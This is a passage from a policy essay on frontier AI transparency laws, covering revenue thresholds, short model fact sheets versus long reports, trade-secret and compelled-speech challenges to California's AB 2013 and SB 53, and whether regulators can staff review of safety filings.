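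The thresholds in the state laws mostly spare small companies the cost of reporting. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A company that can afford that can also afford legal help, and only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must produce the safety summaries. Proposed federal laws go further. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that one draft adds a revenue threshold even for ordinary "frontier developers". Under the FRONTIER Act, only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need licensed assessors.

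Part of the objection is still valid. The transition at $500 million is abrupt. A company that crosses the line one year owes the full set of duties the next, and in Illinois it has 90 days to hire an auditor. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. *Amuse on X* warns of a market with so few assessors that a long wait for an appointment works like a ban, which would hurt a new company more than an established one with money in reserve. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors anticipated this and would have the Government Accountability Office examine the assessor market every year.

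The three states could remove much of the duplication themselves by accepting one shared form for their nearly identical transparency reports.

### A label instead of a report

Perault also argues that most of the proposed disclosures would do little for the people who use AI products. Few customers will read a system card of 200 pages. He suggests a short fact sheet with:

- the date at which the model's training data end
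- the release date
- the supported languages
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- possibly, scores on well-established benchmarks

Developers would publish the sheet with each new base model and correct it when they knew that something material had changed.

This is a good front page, and it looks a lot like the seven basic items that California already requires from every frontier developer. But Perault would apply his proposal to every developer of a base model, including those far too small for the state laws to cover.

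The label would contain too little to replace the longer report. For the invented model, it would leave out the safeguards, the rates of compliance with harmful requests and the existence of configuration D. Most customers won't read about these, but they benefit when someone else does. METR found a weak argument in Anthropic's Risk Report, and a watchdog group used OpenAI's published commitments to accuse the company of breaking them. A few expert readers are enough to justify a long document, provided a short one comes first.

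Even experts can miss the important choices in a long report. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from the GPT-6 Astra system card. When Astra refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. Suppose a model solves 60 tasks out of 100, refuses 20 and fails 20. Its score is 80 per cent by OpenAI's method and 60 per cent if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's choice is cautious and the company disclosed it, but the card doesn't separate it from purely technical details. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, so that every company has to explain its choices under the same headings.

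### Trade secrets and California's training-data law

Under another California law, AB 2013, everything developers must disclose goes to the public. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers 12 categories, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, the act doesn't specify how much detail is enough. It also has no computing or revenue threshold and can cover a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model, so Perault's complaint about startups is much stronger against this law than against SB 53.

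OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries, but neither named a specific dataset. They listed general sources such as public information, data from partners and users, and synthetic data. OpenAI said its datasets include material that "may be protected by copyright". The summaries may well satisfy the law, but a copyright owner or a safety researcher can learn almost nothing from them.

xAI sued instead. By January 2026 it had asked a court to find AB 2013 unconstitutional, partly because the law allegedly takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes.

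The argument has precedents on both sides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute about pesticide test data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for disclosing data a company submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them.

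Both cases were largely about publication. Trade secrecy is a strong objection to publishing detailed lists of training data, but a fairly weak one to filing the same details confidentially with an agency, which leaves the secret mostly intact. The objection still has some force because agencies leak and officials take jobs in industry. In California, SB 53 also protects developers with a redaction rule, while AB 2013's vague standard leaves them to work out that protection themselves.

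### Compelled speech

Keeping reports confidential doesn't settle the free-speech objection, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts are most willing to accept a compelled commercial disclosure if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome.

Perault relies on two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful material, because the requirement made them give opinions on a contested subject. The court applied the First Amendment even though the reports would go only to the government. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a law that made social media companies report their content moderation policies to the attorney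 general twice a year. Perault thinks many proposed AI disclosure requirements would fail for the same reason, since they make developers speculate about future harm.

This is the critics' best argument, and drafters should take it seriously. But neither case concerned a frontier AI law, and much of what the earlier sections recommend reporting is plainly factual. An inspector could check which checkpoint was tested, the token budget, the date of the test and how many harmful requests the model answered. A conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion. SB 53's summaries fall somewhere in between, because they describe assessments the developer carried out under a framework that it wrote itself but that the act required.

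Drafters can reduce the legal risk by how they word each field. Asking "Which tests did you run, on which configuration, and what were the results?" is legally safer than asking "How might this model harm the public?" and would also produce a more useful answer. Until a court rules on one of the frontier laws, the factual fields look fairly secure and the risk summaries less so.

### "Trust but verify"

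Two reports from late 2026 assess the state laws from different perspectives, and both accept disclosure as the place to begin. In *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The report calls the act a critical first step and says that California needs stronger outside evaluation and enough information on serious incidents. Its contributors have varied experience in the field, which also gives some of them an interest in the outcome. One has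 since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser now works at OpenAI.

So far California has acted more on the first half of the slogan than the second, because its act requires no audit and no unredacted filing. Illinois comes closer with its yearly audits. The approach also differs from Perault's label, which would give users a few facts and leave any further disclosure to the company. The mistakes and omissions in published reports suggest that somebody should check developers' claims about their own safety. If those claims were reliable, his label might be enough.

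### Whether regulators can use the filings

The agency needs staff who can understand the reports, but it would not need many. If ten large developers each filed reports on four new models and four internal-use summaries a year, the agency would receive 80 documents. Two full-time specialists could read them all, spending a week on each.

Finding and keeping the two specialists is harder. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The federal government has made the problem worse. Dean Ball, a former White House staff member who now works at OpenAI, wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026) that officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI, the federal testing centre, within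 days of hiring him. CAISI's other staff had reportedly spent much of the spring under a stop-work order. Ball's employer has an interest in how the government tests models, but the centre's completed assessments suggest that the problem is a lack of political support more than a complete lack of ability.

Even the EU AI Office, with its stronger powers, needs people who know which document to demand.

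States could share the work. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential safety reports. A specialist in New York could then flag a problem for colleagues in California and Illinois, if state confidentiality rules allow it. The fees that New York and Illinois charge large developers could help pay the specialists' salaries.

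An agency that can't yet hire enough experts should ask for less at first. It could collect the standard table and a list of changes since the last report, and request logs only when a number looks wrong or an auditor raises a concern. Developers can be required to keep those logs without adding to the agency's work, and the logs would be available if the agency needs to examine them after an incident.
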